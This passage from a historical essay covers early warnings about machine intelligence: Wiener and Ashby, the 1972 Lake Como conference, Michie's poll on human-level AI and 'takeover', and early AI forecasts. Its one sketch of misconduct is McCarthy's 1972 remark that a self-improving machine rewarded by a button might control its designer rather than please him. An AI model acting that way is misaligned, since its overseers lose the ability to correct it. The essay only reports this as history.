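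People close to AI argued both sides in public. A narrower and fairer criticism is that Samuel wrote mostly about whether machines could have a will, and much less about what happens when a machine without one faithfully carries out a badly chosen aim.

### Whether Wiener replied

Wiener is not known to have published a direct answer to Samuel, but *God and Golem, Inc.* discusses Samuel's program by name and takes up the same disagreement in religious terms. Wiener asks whether God can play a serious game against the Devil, as in the Book of Job, when the Devil is one of God's creatures and seems to get all his power to act from God. This is Samuel's principle that nothing comes out that has not been put in, applied to God and the Devil instead of the programmer and the machine.

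Wiener answers that the game is a sham only if the creator is all-powerful and all-knowing, because a creator with limits can lose to something he has made. The inventor of a game-playing machine is a limited creator, and Samuel had lost to his. This shows that a machine can beat its maker at a game even though the maker supplied everything in it, but not that the machine has aims of its own, the claim Samuel most wanted to deny.

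Wiener had moved closer to Samuel's view in some respects by 1964. He wrote that Samuel's checkers program learns "or at least appears to learn", and admitted that some of the statements about it needed clarifying. He told U.S. News & World Report that machines would certainly not learn more than people for a long time, if ever, and that the program had beaten Samuel only until he learned a little more about checkers. (Burck, however, wrote that October that the program beat Samuel consistently.) Both men now thought that people would stay in control as long as they kept learning. Samuel assumed that people would keep learning because they had to in order to build better machines, but Wiener feared that they would find it easier to stop.

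### Ashby's machine that kept itself steady

W. Ross Ashby, an English psychiatrist, is the other cyberneticist sometimes credited with an early warning. He built the homeostat, a device of four connected units. Asaro's *An historical essay on cybernetics* explains that Ashby thought of a machine's goal as keeping certain "essential variables" within a desired range. When one leaves that range, the machine varies other things at random until the essential variables return to it. Ashby thought animals adapt in the same way, by trial and error, without being told what to do in each case.

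Asaro dates the homeostat to 1947. The index to *Volume 11 of W. Ross Ashby's Journal* (Ashby, 1948) lists a note from 1948 headed "Homeostat works", among pages on the machine's circuits, so Ashby may have begun it in 1947 and got it working the next year. A nearby note is about a real case of unstable equilibrium in a country. Ashby was evidently thinking about societies and machines as the same kind of system. He also wrote to Turing about the homeostat, in a letter that Archives Hub summarises, and praised Wiener's *Cybernetics* for showing that the same principles apply to tracking devices, nerves and economies. Turing replied that he had not yet read Wiener.

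Later readers say that Ashby's "Design for a Brain", an article in Electronic Engineering in December 1948, warns that such a machine would come to serve itself. We can't tell from a paraphrase whether Ashby was warning, joking or thinking aloud. The idea would follow from the design, because a homeostat acts to keep its own variables in range and so serves people only if its designer has tied those variables to something people want. But that doesn't prove Ashby had the idea. A machine that served itself would be a different danger from Wiener's, since his machines pursue a purpose we gave them.

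"The Electronic Brain", a popular article that Ashby published in Radio Electronics in March 1949, presents a similar problem. Chuck (2007), writing on a mailing list about old computers, enjoyed its final section, in which, by his summary, a brain built out of homeostats "would come to direct our social order". This suggests that Ashby expected machines to gain power over human affairs, but it doesn't show whether he minded.

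In his later work, Ashby was more interested in what such machines could do for us. In 1952 he published a paper on whether a mechanical chess-player could outplay its designer, the question Wiener and Samuel argued over eight years later. He thought it could. A machine that tries random variations and keeps the ones that work can find moves its designer never supplied, much as natural selection produces animals that nobody designed. This is a better answer to Samuel's principle than any Wiener gave in 1960.

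"Design for an Intelligence-Amplifier" (1956) applies the idea to problems too hard for people. Ashby treated intelligence as the ability to select well from many possibilities, and argued that machines could amplify it as engines amplify muscle strength. The designer states what would count as a solution, and the machine searches until it finds one. Wiener thought people were likely to go wrong in stating what they want, but Ashby shows little alarm about it. McCarthy co-edited the volume in which the paper appeared, so at least one founder of AI knew this side of cybernetics well.

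### How much of the alignment problem they saw

Wiener saw an important part of the alignment problem. He described machines that do harm by pursuing the purpose we gave them, that learn strategies their makers did not foresee, and that act before anyone can correct them. A present-day alignment researcher would recognise all three, so we can say that Wiener saw the same problem in those respects.

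He had much less in common with such a researcher on solutions. He offered no method for giving a machine the right purpose and did not propose research to find one. He wanted people to keep the important decisions for themselves, to think hard about the consequences of new techniques, and sometimes not to use what they had built. On nuclear war, he told U.S. News & World Report that we needed systems to show us what would happen if we pushed the button, and when not to push it, rather than systems to tell us when to push it.

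Other fields can claim Wiener on similar evidence. *The History of AI Rights Research* (2022) includes a version of his comparison of machines with slaves among early discussions related to the moral standing of machines. In *Science*, at least, Wiener set that question aside and wrote about what may happen to the owner. He granted that slavery is bad because it is cruel, then turned to the separate problem of an owner who wants a servant both clever and obedient.

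It is harder to argue that "the cyberneticists" foresaw the alignment problem than that Wiener did. Ashby is the obvious second name, but the case for him depends on the exact wording of a 1948 magazine article. Even if that wording is as alarming as later readers say, in his 1956 paper he saw promise in solving human problems with a machine that searches for whatever its designer specifies.

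## The 1972 meeting at Lake Como

A conference on the social effects of intelligent machines ran from 11 to 15 June 1972 at Villa Serbelloni, the Rockefeller Foundation's centre on Lake Como. Donald Michie chose papers for it, mostly by people he knew in machine intelligence, though he included an article by Joseph Weizenbaum, who was becoming the field's best-known critic. He did not include Wiener's 1960 article. Powell gives the fullest account of the conference, drawing on the foundation's files and on Michie's papers in the British Library.

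### Two years of letters

Michie was discussing the idea with the foundation by August 1970, and they exchanged letters until the meeting. He had written nothing substantial on the subject himself. To show what he had in mind, he sent a 1971 paper by Richard Gregory, a psychologist who had helped found Michie's department.

Gregory argued that nobody agreed on what intelligence was, and that the social effects of machines would depend on which kind of intelligence they had. He also thought that important effects come from causes nobody notices. Horse-drawn buses, for example, led to poor housing in valleys that were hard to drain, where people became ill. He thought that whether a machine should ever act as a judge was a moral question, which no tally of outcomes could answer. The foundation consulted Jacob Bronowski of the Salk Institute, who replied that a conference on the same theme and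 of the same standard deserved support.

Michie's first title was "The Social Responsibility of the Machine Intelligence Worker", but by 1972 it had become "The Social Implications of Machine Intelligence Research". Powell sees this as a move from what researchers ought to do to predicting what would happen, which also allowed for good effects. That may be right, but Gregory had already used "social implications" in the title of his paper, and he thought the most important questions were about the ethics of responsibility, so the new title didn't have to exclude those questions.

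The choice of participants probably did more to exclude them. Besides Michie and McCarthy, the group consisted of Cordell Green of Stanford, John Alan Robinson of Syracuse, Peter Landin of Queen Mary College in London, Daniel Bobrow and Robert Taylor of Xerox's research centre in Palo Alto, Peter Will of IBM, Takayasu Ito of Mitsubishi Electric, and Lord Balfour of Burleigh of the Bank of Scotland, who came as a "lay assessor" with a personal interest in the subject. Nine of the ten had a background in machine intelligence. Michie thought the group was varied, and in one sense it was, since Taylor had spent five years at the Pentagon's research agency and Ito had worked with the Japanese trade ministry. William Olson, who ran the villa, wrote afterwards that the group had badly needed social anthropologists, political scientists and philosophers as well as "computerologists".

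Gregory did not come, perhaps because he had left Edinburgh and the field. Michie also invited Seymour Papert, Nils Nilsson and Bernard Meltzer, but none could attend, and all three worked in AI anyway. One psychologist, Jean Hayes Michie, did travel to Lake Como. Her husband insisted that she was a "bona fide member" of the conference. Olson accepted this, then grouped her with the other participants' wives as a "non-conferee". Green left her out of his written outline of the conference, so what she contributed is now unknown.

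### What they feared and what they proposed

Michie gave each participant two copies of a questionnaire, one for the first day and one for the last. It asked when machines would match adult human intelligence, whether human culture would flourish or atrophy as a result, and how serious the risk of an eventual "take-over" was. (His published poll of computer scientists used the same questions.)

Green's unpublished outline shows what the group discussed. People might lose their freedom by handing decisions to machines, or lose control because they could no longer understand complex systems. Autonomous networks running a city might disregard human values. Machine intelligence might provide "aids for political megalomaniacs", or allow a democracy to become a tyranny through better ways of detecting, persuading and coercing people. Countries might also enter "international cut-throat competition"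 over it.

Green listed about as many benefits as dangers. The benefits included a richer mental life for ordinary citizens and a "major (overwhelming)" contribution to science. He also predicted that people might merge with intelligent computers to form "mixed societies", but he put this in neither group, calling it "controversial as to whether good or bad".

Most of the proposed remedies were technical. The group wanted research on programs that could understand other programs, to help people keep control of complex systems. Green also thought computers might help by checking new policies before anyone adopted them. To guard against megalomaniacs, the group considered having the state monitor and control access to large databases, and find the critical links in society where it could keep watch. But a megalomaniac who ran the state would also run the monitoring, and better detection was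 already on the list of dangers.

Michie published a short account of the meeting in *Nature* in February 1973. He described the danger that city dwellers would come to depend on systems nobody could fully understand or control, and proposed auditing programs and teaching people to use intelligent systems. This danger is closer to the growing dependence in *Erewhon* than to Wiener's badly chosen purpose, since it doesn't require a machine to have the wrong aim, or any aim. Michie left out the megalomaniacs, the democratic tyranny and the international competition.

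The group signed a cautious joint conclusion and sent it to the foundation. The members agreed that computing and automation were already having "increasingly important social consequences", but thought that machine intelligence needed more time to develop. They recommended no action.

Michie wanted to continue and asked for £4,000 for a two-year study with the same group, although Balfour had warned him that there "seemed rather little support" for it. He admitted that the group had treated education and politics only superficially, and planned to consult more experts on them. He then tried to hold a second conference, at Spetsai in Greece, in 1974, 1975 and 1976, but failed each time for lack of money and participants. By then he was looking outside his field, and he invited the Labour minister Shirley Williams and the Oxford historian Michael Hurst, whom he also had in mind as the author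 of a possible book. He raised the subject again at a workshop in Leningrad in 1977, and at some point before 1984 he proposed an undergraduate course at Edinburgh that would cover it.

### Did McCarthy refuse to go?

According to Boden, McCarthy refused because he thought it was too soon to speculate. Powell corrects the claim that he refused, citing a conference document in the Rockefeller archive that names McCarthy as an expert speaker. She also found the speech he planned to give.

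How much this proves depends partly on when the foundation's staff or Michie compiled the document. A programme written in advance would show only that they expected McCarthy to attend. The planned speech has the same limitation, since it dates from 21 April, seven weeks before the meeting. McCarthy's signature on the joint conclusion would be better evidence, as would a remark about him in one of Olson's letters from that week, but Powell doesn't mention either. Still, McCarthy had planned a speech, so he had not refused to come. Boden's version could at most be partly right, if McCarthy agreed to come and then withdrew, but there is no sign that he did.

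Boden's story may have some truth behind it, however. McCarthy ended his planned remarks by telling Michie that he was somewhat doubtful about the conference and that they might just waste each other's time. A story about his reluctance could easily have turned into one about a refusal.

Powell mistakenly places McCarthy at MIT in 1972, though he had moved to Stanford in the early 1960s. The error is small, but her footnote for it cites the same conference document as her footnote for his attendance. If the error comes from that document, the document is slightly weaker evidence that he attended. Some of her other references are hard to follow. Her footnotes for Michie's plans of April 1971 and for the joint conclusion both lead to his correspondence with Balfour from April 1975.

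A more important problem is Powell's source for "too early to speculate", a phrase that she attributes to McCarthy and that is central to her argument. She cites only page 164 of Boden's book, which also contains the sentence she corrects. She therefore relies on Boden for McCarthy's words while rejecting Boden's account of what he did.

### Was "too early" an excuse?

Powell calls the claim that it was "too early" to speculate disingenuous, because people who speculated for days, filled in forecasts and listed specific dangers can't have believed it. She suggests two motives instead, threatened funding and confidence in AI.

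McCarthy's planned speech suggests a simpler explanation. He thought people could probably write programs more intelligent than humans in every way, but this would take fundamental discoveries nobody had made. It might take five years or five hundred. Once a machine equalled a person, the next generation of computers would make it much more intelligent. He didn't expect it to want freedom or power, since someone would have to deliberately program such goals. It would be easier, and better, to write programs that told people how to achieve their own goals. A policy on using such machines could wait, because by the time people understood AI well enough to build it, they would know much more about its consequences.

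McCarthy had thus formed an expectation about timing, design and disposition, and waiting was a fairly natural conclusion. He proposed postponing only policy, so he did not contradict himself by speculating freely in the same text. The charge of insincerity depends largely on such a contradiction.

McCarthy made an exception for systems that improved themselves in ways no human understood, which he thought could be dangerous without precautions. If the designer rewarded such a machine by pressing a button, it might be easier for the machine to control the designer than to please him. McCarthy thought existing attempts to build such systems were too primitive to do harm. Still, he was one of the four men who signed the Dartmouth proposal, and he described this danger in 1972, whereas Bostrom's endnote on early exceptions lists no Dartmouth signatory before Minsky in 1984. Because McCarthy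 made the point in private, it is stronger evidence against the claim that the founders never thought of such a danger than against the claim that they didn't warn anyone.

McCarthy still held much the same opinion eight years later. In *The Real Computer Revolution* (McCarthy, 1980), a talk at an IBM symposium, he predicted that human-level AI would be more revolutionary than any previous scientific development, but declined to discuss its social effects. He said he couldn't say anything sensible about them because he didn't know enough about what such AI would be like, and that almost everyone else knew even less. He deplored the "what if" conferences that Michie and Edward Fredkin held. He feared that if politicians took an interest, they might pass a law "stupefying in its silliness", and computer scientists would end up like the biologists working on recombinant DNA, spending all their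 time arguing against regulations.

So McCarthy's strong dislike of regulation gave him a motive for delay. But people can sincerely believe what suits them, and he repeated this belief in private and in public over many years. Balfour is an even harder case for Powell, because he was a banker with no AI research to protect, yet he wrote to Michie that he was unsure the time was right for "any such exercise".

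Other researchers also thought human-level machines were a long way off, but didn't conclude that they should wait. Firschein and three colleagues (1973) wrote that machines were "still remote" from an intelligence as complex as human thought. But they thought it was increasingly important to understand AI's effects on society, so they imagined future products and judged what each would do. This suggests that researchers sincerely believed the goal was distant, but it also shows that the belief didn't require them to wait.

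The evidence about funding is weaker than it first appears. James Lighthill, a Cambridge mathematician, was reviewing AI for Britain's Science Research Council. He recommended moving money away from building robots and was especially critical of Michie's work. Powell writes that Michie knew this was coming when he set the final agenda. In the February 1972 letter she quotes, Michie demands that Lighthill "either (1) be for us, or (2) get with it". This shows that he was worried about the review, but not that he knew its verdict. Lighthill's survey is dated July 1972, a month after the meeting.

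The threat from Lighthill might explain why Michie, who had written only about dangers in April 1971, later wanted the group to consider benefits too, though he might also have thought that a balanced survey needed both. The threat doesn't explain the delay. Most participants worked in the United States or Japan, where Lighthill had no say over their grants, although Powell notes that government money for basic research was becoming scarcer in America as well. Michie, who had the most to fear from Lighthill, tried hardest to keep the discussion going.

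"Disingenuous" is therefore too strong, at least for McCarthy and Balfour. A fairer criticism is that McCarthy's plan relied on people understanding AI before they could build it. He knew of another way to build it that he thought might be dangerous, but he proposed no means of noticing when attempts stopped being primitive. Developers now build AI systems by training them, without fully understanding how they work. If the wait really might have been only five years, someone should at least have been monitoring progress, and Michie's proposed study could have done some of that.

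### The comparison with AGI

Powell compares the group with researchers who now prioritize AGI over nearer-term harms. The term "AGI" is recent, but using it does not by itself make the comparison presentist, because the participants used "machine intelligence" for machines comparable to humans, and Michie asked about such machines in his questionnaire.

But it does seem to read a present-day quarrel into the past. People now often treat harm from existing systems and danger from AGI as rival subjects, with rival groups of researchers. The Serbelloni group discussed both together. By Michie's account, they considered systems ranging from the industrial controls and data retrieval of the day to networks that would run a city's telephones, sewage, police and insurance. He expected such networks to rely mainly on ordinary computing. A political megalomaniac with a large database doesn't need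 a machine as intelligent as a person, nor do companies or governments that want to persuade and coerce people. McCarthy wanted the meeting to consider what people could build with existing knowledge, though he expected that to matter less than putting computer terminals in homes.

A fair criticism of the group is that it paid too little attention to what computers were already doing in 1972. Weizenbaum made this criticism at the time, and it doesn't require a comparison with AGI.

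### Weizenbaum and his critics

In *Computer Power and Human Reason* (1976), Weizenbaum accused AI researchers, whom he called the "artificial intelligentsia", of failing to question what their work did to humanity. *A Computer and Its Man*, RAND's review of the book, describes the book's purpose as showing that there are things computers ought not to do and research people ought not to carry out.

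The accusation was wrong as a claim about the whole field, since several of its leading members had spent five days on the question. Powell points out that Weizenbaum and the Serbelloni group were both concerned about programs nobody could understand, unintended side effects, and damage to people's image of themselves. In the 1972 article that Michie chose for the conference, Weizenbaum had complained that the typical essay on computers ended by trusting computer scientists to protect everyone else, and several of the participants went on to do much the same.

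Michie and McCarthy attacked the book. Michie accused Weizenbaum of "demagogy" and replied that reason, knowledge and technology were "on balance, forces for good". McCarthy thought one of the book's main points was that computers could never reason as powerfully as people. He also told outsiders that a struggle over jobs and tenure at MIT lay behind the book. Weizenbaum called this bizarre and absurd, and said that McCarthy had misread him. His main point, so far as he had one, was that no single view of the world, whether from computing, science, religion or politics, is enough to understand it.

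The argument was heated, but AI researchers did not all take the same side. In *Review of Joseph Weizenbaum's Computer Power and Human Reason*, Buchanan (1976), a computer scientist at McCarthy's own university, Stanford, wrote that even readers whom the book didn't alarm could benefit from its challenge to "sharpen our moral criteria". Benjamin Kuipers, who reviewed the book alongside McCarthy in a newsletter for AI researchers, thought that it raised important concerns but that Weizenbaum's harsh accusations obscured them. McCarthy collected other people's comments in a computer directory. When the geneticist Joshua Lederberg (1976) sent him a review written for The New York Times, McCarthy asked to add it.

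Weizenbaum was thus not the only one who was worried. The picture of one dissenter facing a complacent field is more accurate about remedies. Weizenbaum wanted researchers to leave some work undone, and Powell found that the Serbelloni group largely refused to consider limits on their research. Among Michie's associates, Gregory came closest to Weizenbaum's position. He proposed that machine intelligence should be substantially different from human intelligence, but he wasn't at the meeting to argue for it.

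### Why nobody listened

In August 2026 the Harvard professor Jill Lepore asked in the Guardian why nobody had listened to warnings about AI. Jonathan Michie, Donald's son, replied in a letter to the newspaper a week later. In the passage in AInauten News' *Why the threat from the rampaging AI machine went ignored* (2026), he calls Lepore's article understandably centred on the United States and describes the 1972 meeting as an international gathering of "AI researchers and others". He credits the group with early concerns about political tyranny, the erosion of human autonomy, and social coercion through automation.

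Green's outline supports all three, although the "others" on the panel were just one banker. But the letter doesn't fit Lepore's question very well, because hardly anyone had the chance to listen. Green never published the outline, and Donald Michie left tyranny and coercion out of his article in Nature. The conclusion sent to the foundation contained no requests. The participants knew the most about these warnings, but few were interested when Michie asked them to continue the work.

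## What a 1972 poll shows about timing and takeover

Only ten men met at Lake Como, but in 1972 sixty-seven computer scientists answered the same questions about the future of machine intelligence. Michie published the results in *Nature* in February 1973, in the same article that described the meeting. This seems to be the earliest known survey of when experts expected human-level AI. Muehlhauser (2016), who studied past forecasts for the grantmaker Open Philanthropy Project, knew of no other conducted before 2005.

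The common claim that the early researchers all expected human-level machines within a generation rests mostly on a handful of quotations. The 1972 poll is a rare chance to compare those quotations with what a larger group thought.

### What the respondents answered

The respondents were British and American, and worked in or near machine intelligence. They answered questions about human-level machines, culture and takeover, and also estimated when the research would produce significant industrial spin-off and when machine intelligence and brain research would contribute to each other. Most expected success to enhance human culture.

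Michie printed the estimates as a graph. Firschein, Fischler and colleagues (1973), in *Forecasting and assessing the impact of artificial intelligence on society*, printed what appear to be the same data as a table. Kaj Sotala, in *Self-assessment in expert AI predictions*, gives the number of people who chose each answer for human-level machines:

| Years until human-level machines | Respondents | Share |
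|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0 | 0% |
| 10 | 1 | 2% |
| 20 | 16 | 25% |
| 50 | 20 | 32% |
| More than 50 | 26 | 41% |

These add up to 63, so four of the 67 presumably skipped the question. *Michie Survey*, a summary by AI Impacts, a project that studies AI forecasts, reports that almost all participants expected to wait more than twenty years. That is too strong, because 17 of the 63 chose twenty years or less, though only one of them chose less than twenty.

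How badly the poll fits the usual story depends on how people used the options. If they picked the nearest number, those who chose fifty years expected to wait at least thirty-five, and nearly three-quarters of the group thought human-level machines were more than a generation away. Muehlhauser instead reads the fifty-year answer as a range from twenty to fifty. On that reading, the 20 people who chose it could include some who expected such a machine in twenty-five years, so the share who expected one within a generation could be anything from 27% to 59%. On either reading, 41% expected to wait more than fifty years. The poll therefore shows that not all of them expected human-level AI within a generation, but it doesn't quite rule out that most of them did.

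People could be excited about the research and still expect a long wait. Michie wrote in the same article that complete working models of an intelligent system, "at the most primitive level, now seem not very far off". He discussed separately how long it would take to bring such a model up to near-human performance. A reader who confuses the two will think he was predicting that human-level machines were close.

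Michie did not explain who chose the sixty-seven, how many others declined, or what they read on the form about "adult human level". AI Impacts notes that it is unclear whether he ran the poll, though he probably did, since he gave the Lake Como group the same questions. The sample may well lean towards early dates, because people seldom enter a field they think will get nowhere in their lifetime.

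### What "takeover" may have meant

Of those who answered the question about an ultimate "takeover" of human affairs, about half called the risk "negligible", most of the rest called it "substantial", and a few called it "overwhelming". Michie gave no exact figures, did not say how many people answered, and mentioned only these three answers. If the form offered no others, someone who thought the risk small but real had to choose between "negligible" and "substantial".

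The question was vague. Michie put "takeover" in quotation marks without defining it, then turned to the Lake Como group's worry about city dwellers and the systems they would depend on. Any respondents who had something like this in mind meant a gradual loss of control, but others may have pictured a robot revolt. The phrase was already familiar. Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory and one of the four men who signed the Dartmouth proposal, wrote in 1963 that people often discussed what to do if machines get smarter than us "and start to take over". He thought this was a long way off, if it ever happened.

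The word "ultimate" also left the date open. A respondent could consistently think that human-level machines were a century away and that takeover was a substantial risk. Michie did not publish how the answers to the two questions were related, so we can't tell whether the people who worried about takeover were the ones who expected intelligent machines soon. A ticked answer also doesn't show that the respondent had thought about takeover before the poll. Still, the poll makes it hard to argue that the idea was foreign to the profession.

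### The famous forecasts

Herbert Simon gave the first of the famous forecasts in a 1957 talk, which he and Allen Newell published the next year. He said that some machines could already think, learn and create, and that "in a visible future" they would handle as wide a range of problems as the human mind. He put dates only on narrower achievements, predicting that within ten years a computer would be world chess champion and another would write music that critics accepted as having considerable aesthetic value.

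Simon's other famous line is that machines would be capable "within twenty years, of doing any work that a man can do". Muehlhauser traces it to 1960, though Bostrom and many others date it to 1965, the year a later book of Simon's came out. The deadline was therefore 1980, not 1985. Muehlhauser also doubts that Simon meant human-level AI, because Simon also said that people would keep a comparative advantage in some jobs, such as operating earth-moving equipment and serving customers face to face.

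This is a weak reason for doubt, because having a comparative advantage at a job doesn't mean being better at it. A lawyer who types faster than any secretary should still hire one, since the lawyer's time is worth more in court. Simon could likewise have believed that machines would be able to do every job, and that people would be left with those where the machines' lead was smallest. In *There Was No 'First AI Winter'*, a 2023 column in Communications of the ACM, the historian Thomas Haigh quotes another, equally sweeping remark of Simon's from 1960, that in "much less than 25 years" we would be able to substitute machines for "any and all human functions in organizations". A better reason for doubt is that Simon may have imagined a different machine for each job, rather than one machine with general intelligence.

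Marvin Minsky said in 1961 that machines might surpass us in general intelligence "within our lifetime". He was 33, so this could have meant a wait of some fifty years. He was more confident in his 1967 textbook on the theory of computation. He was convinced, he wrote, that "within a generation" few parts of the intellect would remain beyond machines and the problem of creating artificial intelligence would be "substantially solved". The usual story is that all the founders of AI made predictions like this, and Minsky's is the clearest example of one who did.

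Jack Good gave more precise dates than either of them, and he kept revising his estimates. In 1959 he guessed that a really useful artificial brain would take twenty years, give or take a factor of 1.5 (about 13 to 30 years). In 1962 he guessed that the intelligence explosion would come in 1978. By 1970 he expected an ultraintelligent machine in about 1994, give or take ten years, which was sixteen years later than his 1962 guess.

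### Three to eight years

The most extreme forecast comes from Brad Darrach's November 1970 Life magazine article about Shakey, a robot at the Stanford Research Institute. According to Darrach, Minsky said that in three to eight years we would have "a machine with the general intelligence of an average human being". It would be able to read Shakespeare, grease a car and play office politics, and a few months later it would be a genius. Darrach reported that other researchers found this a little wishful and asked for fifteen years.

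Minsky denied having said it. The histories by Pamela McCorduck and Daniel Crevier, which Muehlhauser quotes, both report that he wrote a rebuttal when the article appeared. Bertram Raphael, who worked on Shakey and had spent a lot of time with Darrach, told McCorduck that many of the quotations were imaginary or completely out of context. He also said that Darrach described watching the robot go from office to office, when it had never run during his visit. Darrach misspelled the robot's name and called Alan Turing "Ronald". He also claimed that Shakey could explore the moon for months without instructions from earth, but Crevier says that it could barely manage a straight corridor.

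A reporter this careless could easily have invented or garbled a quotation. But Muehlhauser did not find a copy of Minsky's rebuttal, so we don't know whether Minsky denied the whole passage or just the dates. People also sometimes deny having said things they regret telling a journalist.

It is unclear what Minsky actually expected in 1970. In an interview published in 1997, he said he had believed in "realism", citing John McCarthy's remark that hard work would produce an intelligent system in four to four hundred years. Muehlhauser couldn't find McCarthy saying this before 1977, or Minsky endorsing it before 1981, and wondered whether Minsky remembered correctly. But McCarthy made a similar remark in April 1972, writing in his planned speech for Lake Como that the necessary discoveries might take five years or five hundred. That was only seventeen months after the Life article, which makes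 Minsky's recollection more plausible, at least about McCarthy.

Neither the quotation nor the recollection agrees well with Minsky's 1967 textbook. He was convinced then that the problem would be solved within a generation, so he did not think it might take four centuries, but he had not promised it by 1978 either. The textbook is the best evidence we have, because Minsky wrote it himself and published it at the time. Unless he changed his mind in the next three years, he probably expected human-level machines by the 1990s.

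### Counting the forecasts

To get beyond famous examples, Jonathan Wang and Brian Potter of MIRI searched the online literature and found 257 predictions about AI from 1950 to 2012, of which 95 gave a date for its arrival. Armstrong and Sotala analysed those 95 in *How We're Predicting AI*, and later summarised the results with ÓhÉigeartaigh in *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions* (2014). Over a third of the predictions put AI 15 to 25 years away, whatever year they were made, and experts did this as much as non-experts.

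Most of the people in the collection who made predictions before 1980 expected AI to take fifty years or more, which doesn't fit the old joke that AI is always twenty years away. Grace (2015), in *Michie and overoptimism*, pointed out that the collection contains only eleven predictions from before 1980 other than Michie's poll. (There seem to be twelve, but one is the same poll, entered again by accident under Firschein and Coles.) The poll has 63 respondents, so counting each person once gives 74 predictions. In the poll, 46 people chose fifty years or more, which is 62% of the 74 even if all eleven of the others expected AI within twenty years.

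The median answer in the poll was fifty years, which turned out to be a much better guess than twenty. Grace also observed that it was later than the median in almost all the surveys since, which was mostly thirty to forty years. This partly reflects the poll's answer options, since someone who expected to wait thirty-five years might have rounded up. But computer scientists in 1972 don't seem to have been more optimistic than their successors, although they had seen far fewer years of disappointment.

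The difference probably arises because the collection consists mainly of predictions from people who chose to publish a date. Sotala put the other predictions into the same time bands as the poll and found them clearly more optimistic. Armstrong and colleagues rightly treat this as a single data point, and it compares answers from one year with predictions from six decades. The explanation is still plausible, because a researcher who expects a breakthrough in fifteen years is more likely to publish a prediction than one who has no idea when it will come. Muehlhauser found that the vast majority of early AI publications give no estimate of when human-level machines would arrive.

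Muehlhauser also looked at who had made the predictions. Of 65 individual forecasts in one version of the collection, only five came from the earliest AI scientists. Another 18 came from futurists who knew each other in the 1990s, and 23 came from a single series of interviews in 2011 and 2012. The people who gathered the forecasts worked for MIRI, and he suspects that people with other contacts would have found a rather different set.

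### People who weren't persuaded

Muehlhauser thinks AI hype peaked between 1956 and 1973, but that later writers often exaggerate it. He found several people who were unimpressed at the time. At a 1961 panel discussion, John Pierce, who directed research at Bell Labs and did not claim to be an expert on computers, described the limits of existing programs. McCarthy told him that his general picture was "almost completely false". Minsky said that an IBM 704, a 1950s computer, might be as intelligent as a man in fairly broad areas if only it had more memory, although he doubted it. Pierce replied that he was "not at all converted", and asked whether he would live to see Minsky's predictions come true.

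Shannon, also on the panel, was closer to Pierce. He thought that recognising patterns and translating languages might need a new type of computer, which would be very hard to invent. He also described a chart by the mathematician Ed Moore that showed the range of opinion among computer scientists, from those who saw computers as glorified slide rules to those who felt that computers were already doing something close to thinking.

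In 1960 the psychologist J. C. R. Licklider, who later ran the Pentagon office that paid for much of American AI research, cited an Air Force study group's estimate that machines would not do much thinking of military significance on their own until 1980. He expected people and computers to work as partners in the meantime, which he wrote "may be 10 or 500" years.

The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus went furthest, comparing AI to alchemy in a 1965 report for RAND. Muehlhauser finds Dreyfus's criticisms largely correct and guesses that he would have found them persuasive at the time. He admits that he can't be sure, because he can't read the report without knowing what happened in the next fifty years.

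### Was there a first AI winter?

Haigh argues that the first "AI winter" never happened. Money and interest are usually said to have dried up from about 1974 to 1980, after the founders' promises failed. But membership of SIGART, the main American society for people interested in AI, roughly doubled between 1969 and 1973, to 1,241, and reached 3,500 by the middle of 1978. SIGART's parent professional body grew by less than half between 1969 and 1978, so the increase wasn't just due to the growth of computing. The phrase "artificial intelligence" also became steadily more common in books throughout the 1970s, according to Google's word counts.

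Haigh thinks the story comes from a few elite laboratories that had depended on large, informal grants from the Pentagon's research agency. Those grants became harder to get, and the laboratories' members later gave the speeches and wrote the memoirs. The name "AI Winter" also came after the supposed event. Haigh's *How the AI Boom Went Bust* (2024) traces it to a 1984 panel, where Drew McDermott of Yale described a collapse that might happen in the next five years. People named it after the nuclear winter scientists were then debating. Something much like the collapse he described did happen at the end of the decade.

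The usual story still has some support. Money became scarcer in places. Lighthill's report, published in 1973, damaged AI research in Britain, though a 2021 version of Wikipedia's *AI winter* exaggerates when it describes the "complete dismantling" of the field in England, since it also lists universities where the research continued. The mood also changed at some of the leading laboratories. The computer designer Danny Hillis told McCorduck that AI at MIT seemed to be growing explosively when he visited in 1974, but that the problems looked harder when he joined the laboratory a few years later. Membership figures can't refute this, because a field can grow while its best-funded members suffer. The figures measure how many people were interested in AI, not how much money they had or how soon they expected success.

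The AI winter can't explain the long forecasts in Michie's poll, because the sixty-seven computer scientists answered in 1972, before Lighthill's report appeared and two years before the winter is supposed to have begun. Many of them were already cautious. They had seen machine translation lose its American funding in 1966 and simple neural networks fall out of favour by the end of the 1960s.

### How a few forecasts came to stand for the field

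Retellings often turn one person's forecast into a general opinion. Brewminate's *The Perceptron AI Promised Human-Like Machines in 1958* attributes the disputed words from Life to "experts like Marvin Minsky", although Life attributed them only to Minsky, who denied saying them. Careful writers do something similar. Armstrong and colleagues cite Darrach's Life article as their example of a prediction that AI was just around the corner. Haigh, though sceptical about the AI winter, writes that the early practitioners of AI "consistently and spectacularly overestimated" their methods, but quotes only Simon.

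Forecasts can also become more extreme when people repeat them. In his 1988 magazine column *AI: great expectations*, the MIT roboticist Rodney Brooks wrote that a distinguished Stanford professor had predicted in 1962 that programming would be obsolete by 1963, because people would talk to neural networks in English. When Brooks republished the column in 2025, he went back to what was probably the source, a paper by Bernard Widrow. Widrow had written that people would teach a new type of computer "with the language of men, not with machine language", but gave no date. He planned to build a bigger machine within a year, and Brooks had apparently combined this plan with the prediction. Brooks admitted "overstating the things that I said he was overstating".

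By 1972, people in or near the field commonly expected human-level machines to take several decades or more, and a substantial minority expected them in about twenty years. Hardly anyone expected them within ten. No one had polled the field by 1960, and optimism may have been more widespread then. It was certainly strong among some of the founders, who ran the leading laboratories and got most of the attention. Bostrom's claim that the founders thought human-level AI was close is right about Simon and, on a loose sense of "close", about Minsky, but wrong about Shannon. It may also be right about the young McCarthy, since the roboticist Hans Moravec later wrote that McCarthy had started his Stanford laboratory in 1963 to build a fully intelligent machine in a decade.

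## What Fredkin, Minsky and others wrote from the 1970s to the 1990s

Minsky was one of the founders most confident that human-level machines were coming, and he also wrote about what would happen next. In a 1966 article for Scientific American, he predicted that once programs could genuinely improve themselves, "a rapid evolutionary process will begin". He thought it unreasonable to think machines would become nearly as intelligent as people and then stop. He expected their presence to change human life utterly, whether or not we could keep some control over them, "assuming that we would want to".

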